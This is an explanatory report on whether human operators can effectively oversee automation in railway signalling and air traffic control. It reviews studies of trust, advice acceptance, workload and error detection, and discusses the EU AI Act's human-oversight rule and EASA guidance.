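Balfe and colleagues studied trust in ARS at four British signalling centres. They made 24 observations, three at each of eight workstations, always from 4.30 to 6 pm. The 21 signallers, all men, had used ARS for at least five years. An observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds and afterwards gave him a questionnaire with 19 statements, such as "I trust ARS".

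| Activity | What it included | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Chatting, reading, making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | Setting routes or giving ARS other commands | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | Talking about the current traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |

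Signallers at one centre also spent time operating level crossings by camera. Only three observations included a significant infrastructure problem, so the results mostly describe normal running.

The researchers chose the centres partly by reputation. Signallers at the second centre reportedly used ARS a lot, but that centre had both the workstation with the least intervention (4 percent of the time) and the one with the most (13 percent). Signallers at the same workstation also differed in how much they intervened, although they had almost identical traffic.

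On average, the signallers were neutral about trusting ARS. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it did so in disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet the signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observations. Many laboratory experiments let people only switch the automation on or off, so anyone who distrusts it has to stop using it. Signallers have other options, such as blocking ARS with reminders or setting a route before it does.

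To relate trust to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers at each workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for monitoring, intervention and quiet time. Excluding repeat observations and two with significant disruption left 19 signallers. The eight who intervened least differed significantly from the five who intervened most on seven of the 19 statements, including "I trust ARS", and had the more favourable view on all seven.

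The researchers also expected distrustful signallers to monitor more, but found no significant differences between the high and low monitoring groups. No signaller left his workstation for three minutes or more.

#### Why understanding mattered most

Earlier laboratory studies had found that trust depends mainly on how reliable and competent the automation is. In this study, none of the three statements about competence distinguished signallers who intervened a lot from those who intervened little, but two of the three about understanding did: "I understand how ARS works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does". Signallers with more quiet time were also more likely to find ARS easy to understand.

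Signallers have used ARS for years and largely agreed about when it performs well and when it doesn't, so its competence could not explain why some stepped in more than others. They differed more in whether they could predict what it would do. A signaller who can predict ARS can leave it alone until it is about to make a mistake, while one who can't may set the route manually to be sure.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. Balfe and colleagues tested 19 statements against three activities and found nine significant differences in 57 comparisons, when about three would be expected by chance alone. The smallest p-value among the seven differences for intervention is about 0.016, so none would pass a strict correction for 19 tests, which requires p < 0.0026. All seven point the same way, but they are not independent evidence, because someone who likes ARS will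 tend to answer many of the statements favourably.

The questionnaire also measured whether signallers thought they understood ARS, not whether they actually did. Signallers who rarely intervene may have fewer chances to discover that they have misunderstood ARS, so intervening less could be a cause of feeling that they understand it as well as a result. The study did not assess whether the interventions reduced delays. Trust also can't fully explain how often signallers intervene, because one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, though both days ran smoothly.

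### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

A conflict between two aircraft usually has several safe solutions. One controller might turn the first aircraft behind the second, and another might slow the second down. If a tool recommends the speed change to the controller who would have chosen the turn, the advice is still safe, but the controller has to assess a solution they would not have thought of. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) uses the title's term for how closely a machine's apparent way of solving a problem matches the operator's.

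Earlier projects could not guarantee that their software would solve conflicts as controllers do, so Westin used solutions from controllers instead. Sixteen participants from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees and averaging 2.5 years' experience, first resolved a set of conflicts by hand. After two weeks of preparation, they worked on the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but safe solution. Westin rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers later said they had not recognised their own solutions.

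The controllers accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues' (p = 0.005). They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. The difference in acceptance is large, considering that every solution was safe and the controllers had been told the advice would always solve the conflict.

Controllers still rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions, possibly because people do not always solve the same conflict the same way. Westin analysed the manual solutions from three experiments and found that controllers were consistent in their broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of the other or behind it, but not in the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how much. A replay may therefore include details that the controller would not choose again.

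Controllers may also dislike being advised, whatever the source. Westin tested this with five experienced controllers, telling them in some runs that the advice came from another controller and in others that it came from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so the experiment could not show whether the source or the match made a difference. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group slightly preferred the human adviser, although the solutions were the same.

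Traffic complexity affected acceptance about as much as the match did. The Shannon controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0 percent in simpler traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the advice fully. If so, a high acceptance rate in a busy sector may partly reflect a lack of time to check the advice.

Later results are less clear. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers, including Westin's experiment with nine trainees. The trainees accepted 77.8 percent of advice that matched their own style and 66.7 percent of advice that did not, but the difference was not significant. In a larger experiment with 34 controllers, the effect of personalised advice varied between scenarios. The survey concludes that personalisation tends to raise acceptance, which fairly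 summarises the direction of the results, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### When the tool shares the controller's mistakes

Personalised advice is practical because controllers can quickly assess solutions they recognise, while a tool whose advice they mostly reject adds to their work. But a tool that learns from a controller's past decisions may also learn the bad ones. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

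A tool that copies the controller provides no second opinion. Suppose a controller's first solution is flawed in 50 of 1,000 hypothetical conflicts. A tool that is also wrong 5 percent of the time, but independently of the controller, would propose a sound solution in about 47 of those 50 cases, giving the controller a reason to reconsider. A perfect copy would propose the same flawed solution in all 50, and the agreement might make the controller more confident in it.

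The independent adviser also has drawbacks. It would propose a flawed solution in about 48 of the 950 conflicts where the controller's first idea was sound, and the controller would have to reject it each time. In most of the remaining conflicts, it might propose a sound but unfamiliar solution, which takes longer to check. Whether the adviser is worth using despite these drawbacks depends on how serious the flaws are and how well controllers spot them.

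Westin's experiments can't show whether controllers accept poor advice more readily when it matches their own solutions, because all the advice was safe. They show that controllers prefer familiar solutions to unfamiliar ones of acceptable quality. To measure the risk, researchers would have to offer controllers some of their own poor solutions as advice and see whether they accepted these more often than equally poor solutions from colleagues.

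One compromise is to balance familiarity against efficiency. In a study the survey describes, controllers most favoured advice that closely matched their usual behaviour. Advice that balanced familiarity with a shorter travel time came a close second, and the most efficient advice was less popular. The survey also suggests starting with highly personalised advice and gradually making it more efficient as controllers get used to the tool. Both ideas address inefficiency better than unsafe habits. A more sensible approach to safety would be to check every candidate solution by a method that does not depend on the controller's past decisions, and use personal preference only to choose among those that pass.

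Personalisation also needs a lot of data. Researchers recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios to model two controllers, and the models predicted only changes of heading. One controller, who was highly consistent, accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own preferred solution. The other had less radar experience and was more open to alternatives. If this pattern held more widely, experienced controllers would benefit most from personalised advice, but two people are too few to establish it.

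### Letting controllers choose which flights to hand over

Personalisation tries to make advice easier to accept, whereas dividing the flights between controller and software would avoid most of the advice. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) tested this division with six Maastricht controllers, who had an average of 14.8 years' experience. Each worked the same 90 minutes of traffic in two combined sectors, with about 21 flights on the screen at a time.

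Each approaching flight's colour showed whether the researchers suggested that the controller or the software should handle it. The controllers could ignore the suggestion and move flights between themselves and the software at any time. Each controller received a different set of suggestions, and none knew the rule behind them.

| Controller | Flights suggested for the software | Share of flight time the software handled |
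|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing height by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing height by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering through the Jever sector | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the Delta sector | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

The suggestions had little effect. Controller 5, who was advised to keep every flight, delegated slightly more than controller 6, who was advised to delegate them all. Only controller 3 seriously tried to follow the suggestions, after noticing that the software was handling one whole sector. Even then, controller 3 delegated 46 percent of the flight time in the other sector, where the suggestion was to delegate none.

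So the controllers used the automation but rejected the suggested allocation of flights. They mostly decided based on the surrounding traffic and the type of flight, whereas the suggestions were based on each flight separately. The software resolved conflicts between its own flights by changing their height, but it could not turn an aircraft or give it a more direct route, so controllers often took a flight, gave it one instruction and handed it back. They handled flights for only 23 percent of the total flight time but issued 51 percent of the instructions, which may explain why delegating more flights was not associated with lower workload ratings.

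The controllers' trust changed much more than their use of the software. Before the trial, most said they trusted automation in general. After ten minutes of training, they trusted this software very little, yet they went on to delegate most of their flights to it. By the end, their trust had largely recovered, mainly because they had seen the software perform well. They could delegate flights despite their early distrust because they could watch the software and take back any flight.

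All six controllers, however, said they paid less attention to the automated flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. They also had to resolve any conflict between an automated flight and one of their own. One controller was surprised by a short-term conflict alert because the automated flight was hidden in what the controller called "a sea of blue aircraft".

The trial was small, and each controller tried only one set of suggestions, so personal habits can't be separated from the effects of the rule. Traffic was fairly light, with no wind and no radio calls. De Rooij later ran a more realistic experiment with more capable software that communicated better. The experiment compared a simple allocation by traffic flow with one that accounted for how flights would interact. Controllers preferred the second, which was also slightly more efficient. Their preference fits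 the reasons controllers gave in the first trial for ignoring the suggestions.

### Good advice at a bad moment

In Germany, the difficulty is getting an automated assistant's advice carried out. DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that manages the rail network, is piloting ADA-PMB, an assistant that advises dispatchers. Dispatchers oversee long stretches of line and decide, for example, which train should go first. Signallers then set the routes. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) explains that the company wanted the assistant to help dispatchers most in stressful situations with many conflicts.

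The assistant takes a snapshot of the trains, tracks and timetable and works out the routes and speeds open to each train. An optimiser then has 60 seconds to look for the combination that causes the least delay at passenger stops, weighted by train priority. As it searches, it keeps track of the best plan found so far and a lower limit on the delay any plan could achieve. If the best plan has 105 minutes of weighted delay and the lower limit is 100, the plan is within about 5 percent of the best possible. The assistant uses a plan only if this gap is no more than 10 percent. It then checks the plan against the latest train positions and turns it into recommendations, such as letting one train overtake another or moving a train to a different track.

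DB InfraGO chose optimisation over machine learning partly because it must show that it treats all train companies equally. With an optimiser, it can prove how close a plan is to the best one, whereas a machine-learning system's choice of plan is hard to explain.

The dispatcher reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main control system and judges whether the advice is reasonable. If it is, the dispatcher phones the signaller. Zieger and Richta say that dispatchers leave recommendations unused because of this procedure, especially under heavy stress with many conflicts. The assistant therefore helps least in the conditions the company designed it for. Dispatchers may trust the advice and still not use it, because they have to find time for the call.

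The planned solution is to show recommendations in the main control system. If the dispatcher accepts one, the system will send it to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. The two will need to talk only if they disagree. Hannah Richta of DB InfraGO told a conference in November 2025 that the assistant was active in four regions, Railway Gazette International reported. At the time, the company planned to put the recommendations on dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and to have the full system, including digital messages to signallers, in place by the end of 2027. The first step depends on a new control system, PRISMA, going live.

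Zieger and Richta report positive and critical feedback from users but no acceptance rate. Dispatchers can anonymously give each recommendation a thumbs up or down, but this would not show whether anyone carried it out. A useful record would distinguish between recommendations that dispatchers rejected, those they agreed with but had no time to pass on, and those they never read. Better recommendations might reduce rejections, while a quicker way to pass them on would help only when dispatchers agreed but lacked time.

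The pilot offers a way to test how much the phone call matters. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, the signaller is also the dispatcher and can act on a recommendation without calling anyone. If these signallers follow much more of the advice than dispatchers elsewhere with similarly heavy traffic, the call is probably the main obstacle. If they don't, the digital messages planned for 2027 may make less difference than the company hopes.

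## Whether a lighter workload makes for better oversight

German dispatchers leave advice unused when they are busiest, so it is natural to think that operators with less to do would supervise automation better. A common argument for automation builds on that idea. It has five premises:

1. Automation lowers the operator's workload.
2. The capacity this frees stays free.
3. Operators spend it watching the automation.
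4. Watching reveals errors in time.
5. Operators can then correct them.

The argument holds only if all five are true. If automation halves the work and managers then double the traffic, the operator has no more time to watch than before.

### Automation lowers workload, but not always

Automatic Route Setting lowered signallers' average workload rating by more than two points on a nine-point scale. But Dutch signallers reported more work with self-driving trains, and American controllers seem to have worked harder with a planning tool.

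Inexperience could explain the result with the planning tool, but practice would not fix the mismatch between the Dutch trains and the signallers' way of handling delays. To test whether a system lightens workload, a control room can simply collect workload ratings from all its staff before and after introducing it.

### Where the freed capacity goes

*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes a NASA simulation in which automation took over most of the work of keeping aircraft apart so that controllers could use the freed capacity to handle far more traffic. Over four afternoons in early 2010, fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors worked eight high-altitude sectors in the central United States. (The abstract gives the number of participants as fifteen, but the paper's list adds up to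 thirteen.) Each scenario lasted three hours and had 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, and controllers changed over every hour.

The software looked for conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead and sent solutions straight to the aircraft. It involved the controller only if the solution would cause a long delay or a drastic change of altitude. If a conflict remained two minutes before the loss of separation, the software sent one or both aircraft an instruction to turn. Controllers steered traffic around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and dealt with the exceptions.

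The sectors averaged between 19 and 29 aircraft and peaked at 62, although their normal limit was 18. Workload ratings rose with bad weather and tight arrival schedules, but not with the number of aircraft. On a seven-point scale, mental workload averaged 4.75 with storms and 3.67 without. Controllers found the easy periods dull and the stormy, crowded ones intense, so in bad weather they had plenty to do besides watching the software. The simulation had no manual runs, so it cannot show how much work the automation saved.

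Prevot and colleagues wrote 1,450 losses of separation into the scenarios that would have happened if nobody had intervened. Only 42 occurred, but that is still one every 17 minutes across the eight sectors. In 34 of them, the aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other. The researchers reviewed recordings of each loss and sometimes found more than one cause.

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses |
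|---|---|
| Software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% |
| New conflict after the software had ordered an emergency turn | 24% |
| Weakness in the planned solutions | 19% |
| Controller's error | 12% |
| Controller's solution clashed with the software's | 12% |
| Mistake by the people playing the pilots | 5% |

Employers can also use the freed capacity to manage with fewer staff. In Europe, two people usually control an en-route sector. The radar controller instructs the pilots, and the planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors. To address staff shortages, the German Aerospace Center is testing single-controller operation, in which one person does both jobs with the help of extra software.

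*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (2025) reports the first simulation, which had seven controllers with an average of 8.6 years' experience. They worked an unfamiliar sector at 40 and 80 percent of its declared capacity, the most aircraft it may accept in a given period. When working alone, they had six extra tools, including one that highlighted conflicts and another that proposed conflict-free paths. The table covers 11 runs with two controllers and 14 with one, each 47 minutes long.

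| | Two controllers | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| Radar controller's time talking on the radio, light traffic | 395 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Radar controller's time talking on the radio, heavy traffic | 608 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong height, light traffic | 4.3 per run | 5.8 per run |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong height, heavy traffic | 10 per run | 9.3 per run |
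| Time to answer a workload prompt | 8.3 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Losses of separation, all runs | 7 | 0 |

The difference in losses of separation was not significant. Workload ratings during the runs did not differ significantly either, and averaged 2.39 out of 5 across all conditions. Controllers answered the prompts significantly faster when alone, which suggests a lower workload, but in a separate analysis of the same simulation they reported a higher workload when alone. The slower answers in pairs may only mean that the two controllers were talking to each other.

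The comparison also favoured the lone controller, because in the single-controller runs every aircraft could receive common instructions by text message, while the pairs relied on the radio. Text messaging alone saved the radar controller several minutes of talking per run, so the results do not show that the six tools can replace a colleague.

A second study, Hunger and Materne's *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, tested twelve controllers with traffic above 80 percent of capacity. It again found no significant difference in workload ratings, but this time controllers answered the prompts significantly more slowly when alone. The heavier traffic may have used up the spare capacity that controllers still had in the first study. However, a 10 percent increase in traffic raised workload by 10 percent for a lone controller, compared with 14 percent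 for a pair.

The saving in staff is also smaller than it looks. One controller handling 80 percent of a pair's traffic handles 60 percent more than each member of the pair. But the first paper cites an assumption that a second controller adds 60 percent to a sector's capacity, so one person without special tools could handle 62.5 percent (1 ÷ 1.6) of what a pair can. On that assumption, the tools and text messages raise a lone controller's capacity by about 28 percent.

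More importantly for oversight, the planner is a second person who can notice errors. The researchers suggest that a planner could have caught some of the wrong exit heights in light traffic. A centre that removes the planner therefore uses up the freed capacity and loses a check on errors.

Managers could preserve the spare capacity by capping traffic at its old level or keeping two people on duty. The German results also suggest that a controller working alone need not be overloaded. But a controller who is as busy as before has no extra attention to give and now has more automation to watch.

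### Whether operators watch

Even when automation leaves operators with spare capacity, they may not use it for oversight. Signallers using ARS spent about half their time monitoring and more than a fifth chatting, reading or making tea. Maastricht controllers paid less attention to the flights they had handed to software, although they were still responsible for them.

Operators can spend time away from the screen without neglecting their work. The ARS signallers watched more actively when a platform closed, and an operator who rests when little is happening could be more alert later. This works if the operator gets a cue to look. In the signalling experiment, a colleague announced the platform closure, but nobody announces a conflict that the software has missed.

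The design of the screen can make it harder to find a conflict that the software has missed. NASA's high-traffic display showed most aircraft as a symbol with an altitude. A full label appeared only if the software predicted a conflict soon or the controller asked for one. With 60 aircraft in a sector, a full label for each would probably be unreadable, but a display that shows the most detail where the software has found a problem gives the controller less help in finding problems elsewhere.

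### Whether they notice errors in time

Controllers follow traffic less well when they monitor it than when they control it. Those who only watched heavy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about it, and controllers with the most automation were slower to find conflicts than those who kept some routine tasks. In the high-traffic simulation, software detected conflicts late or not at all in about 27 of the 42 losses of separation, and the controllers did not make up for it. The paper does not report how many of the software's misses the controllers caught, so their success rate as a backup is unknown.

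Extra traffic makes this backup role harder for a simple mathematical reason. With n aircraft in a sector, the number of pairs that could come into conflict is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

With 18 aircraft, the normal limit, there are 153 pairs of aircraft. At the simulated peak of 62, there are 1,891, about 12 times as many pairs for 3.4 times as many aircraft. Controllers can dismiss most pairs at a glance because the aircraft are far apart or at different heights, but a controller who tries to check the software's work still has far more to check at the peak.

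Some evidence is more encouraging. Experienced controllers sometimes delay on purpose, so a late response doesn't always mean they noticed the problem late. In the NASA experiment on routine tasks, controllers missed only about 4 percent of conflicts when nearly everything else was automated. However, finding conflicts was their main job in that experiment. Controllers may look less carefully when they are overseeing software that they believe is already searching for conflicts.

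### Whether they can correct errors

Noticing an error does not guarantee a good correction. In about five of the 42 losses, the controller and the software issued clashing solutions to the same conflict. In about ten, an emergency turn ordered by the software led to another conflict. These turns also left aircraft without a planned path, so the controller had to work out a new one. When asked which additional jobs the software should do, controllers most often chose planning these new paths.

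A complete failure of the automation would be worse, because controllers could not be expected to take over a sector with 62 aircraft when the normal limit is 18, however much manual practice they had. The fallback would have to be a second automated system or a way to quickly reduce traffic, including aircraft already in the sector.

Operators rarely need to take over all the work from the automation, though. If the software misses one conflict, the controller has to move one aircraft. The Australian students with more automation eventually resolved about as many missed conflicts as those with less. Signallers can correct errors even more easily because their trains can wait at a red signal.

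The same students missed more conflicts when their workload was above their own average, so these findings don't justify keeping operators busy for its own sake. A lighter workload can help oversight by preventing overload, but operators also need a reason to look and a display that makes errors visible.

### Five design measures

Designers have several ways to improve oversight besides lowering workload. Researchers have tried three of them with experienced controllers, and two remain proposals.

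| Measure | Evidence from experienced operators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some routine tasks with the controller | Eight retired controllers | Faster detection, but possibly more missed conflicts |
| Choose a middle level of automation | Five current or recently retired controllers | Most losses of separation, but traffic also changed |
| Automate whole flights | Six Maastricht controllers and a later experiment | Controllers delegated most flights but watched them less |
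| Show the machine's intentions | Workshops with expert controllers | Performance not yet measured |
| Practise manual control | None | Controllers' federation recommends it |

The mixed results for routine tasks come from a single small experiment. Designers would do better to test which tasks help controllers update their picture of the traffic than to give them back routine work in general.

In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues found problems at a middle level of automation, although that level seems a natural compromise between overload and boredom. Their NASA simulation took five radar controllers through four phases, from present-day tools to nearly complete automation of separation, with six 40-minute runs in each phase.

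| | Current | Minimum | Moderate | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic compared with normal | Same | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | About 2 times |
| Aircraft with a data link | None | About 25% | About 50% | All |
| Who resolves conflicts | Controller | Controller, with planning tools | Controller, with suggested solutions | Software, except for special cases |
| Conflicts the software detected | 390 | 486 | 727 | 720 |
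| Self-rated awareness, from −5 to 13 | 4.87 | 7.00 | 5.60 | 10.93 |

The researchers expected workload to fall and awareness to rise with each phase. Instead, workload rose and awareness fell in the moderate phase, which also had 15 of the 25 losses of separation. Controllers asked the software for a solution in only 22 percent of conflicts and rejected 54 percent of its solutions, so they accepted its advice in about one conflict in ten. Gomez and colleagues suggest that controllers kept working as they do now and used the software as a source of information.

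The moderate phase also had heavier traffic than the two before it, and an awkward mix of aircraft that needed voice instructions and aircraft that could take text. The experiment therefore can't show that a middle level of automation is worse in itself. Lack of practice doesn't easily explain the result either, since all the controllers did the phases in the same order and had more experience by the third than by the second. Designers should still not assume that a middle level is safe. The high awareness ratings in the maximum phase also need caution, because controllers in an earlier experiment thought they knew the traffic equally well when they were only watching it.

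Automating whole flights removes much of the advice that controllers ignored in the moderate phase, but manual flights can still conflict with automated flights that nobody has been monitoring.

Showing what the automation is about to do could help with that problem. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) designed a display for CODA, the European assistant that adjusts its help to the traffic and the controller's state. The display shows who has each task, the assistant's proposed action and a brief reason for it. In one mode, the assistant only monitors and informs, while in another it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In the most active mode, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

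If a controller isn't paying attention, an action that needs confirmation doesn't happen, but one that the controller has to veto goes ahead. Veyrié and colleagues limit this risk by giving the assistant only non-critical tasks and leaving separation to the controller. Expert controllers helped shape the design in workshops, but the paper does not measure whether the display helps them catch errors.

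Manual practice has the least evidence of the five, though the case for it is reasonable. Controllers could safely switch off the software in a quiet hour, but that would prepare them poorly for a failure in heavy traffic. Practising for heavy traffic would need a simulator, and nobody has shown how much simulator practice controllers need.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a specific rule on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

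- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

These duties apply to rail and aviation only through each sector's own laws. The Act lists rail and aviation law in Section B of its Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems under Section B, and Article 14 is not one of them.

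The AI Act amended the sector laws. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) explain in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that lawmakers must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write detailed rules for those sectors. The 2026 amendment added the same instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Lawmakers can still adapt the requirements they take into account. Article 14 places no duty on the supplier of an air traffic or signalling tool until a sector rule adopts some version of it.

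The instruction also covers only AI systems that are safety components. The 2026 amendment excludes software that serves only efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that generates instructions for keeping aircraft apart would almost certainly qualify. Software that only recommends the order of trains might not, because the interlocking prevents unsafe routes. ARS probably falls outside the Act altogether because it follows rules that people wrote. EU law does not apply to British signal boxes in any case.

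In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already responded to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The proposal covers human factors, among other areas, and a second was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). As part of this work, EASA intends to amend the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing.

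EASA's guidance distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that acts under their oversight, and the second issue of its concept paper on AI covers both (EASA, 2024). A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, adds advanced automation, where the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. These documents are guidance and proposals, so a supplier does not break the law by departing from them.

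### Whether anyone has to prove that oversight works

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which should mean that they can detect its errors, but it sets no detection rate, time limit or test with real operators. A supplier could provide clear displays, training and a stop button without showing that anyone would press the button in time. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the article requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for keeping aircraft apart.

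In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether the evidence covers unusual conditions. An authority could reasonably demand a detection test on that basis, but the paper does not prescribe one.

The same paper says that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if their output is fully and independently verified. The soundness of that exemption depends on how reliable the verification is, so if a person verifies the output by checking a screen, the regulator needs to know how many errors that person misses.

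General safety law may fill part of the gap. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their equipment, procedures and staffing, and Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 requires railways to assess the risks of significant changes. An assessment could include a test of error detection, but neither regulation sets a standard for it.

Such a test is possible before most AI tools enter service. Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI for cockpits and air traffic operations rooms was still at the research and development stage. Researchers could plant errors in simulated shifts and count how many the operators correct in time. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95 percent confident that operators miss fewer than 5 percent of errors. If the true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of catching n errors in a row would be:

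chance = 0.95ⁿ

This falls below 5 percent when n reaches 59, so the operators would have to catch all 59 planted errors. Planting many errors in one shift would make the operators more alert and the test too easy. With one error per shift, twelve operators would need about five shifts each, and somewhat more in practice because errors caught by the same person are not independent evidence.
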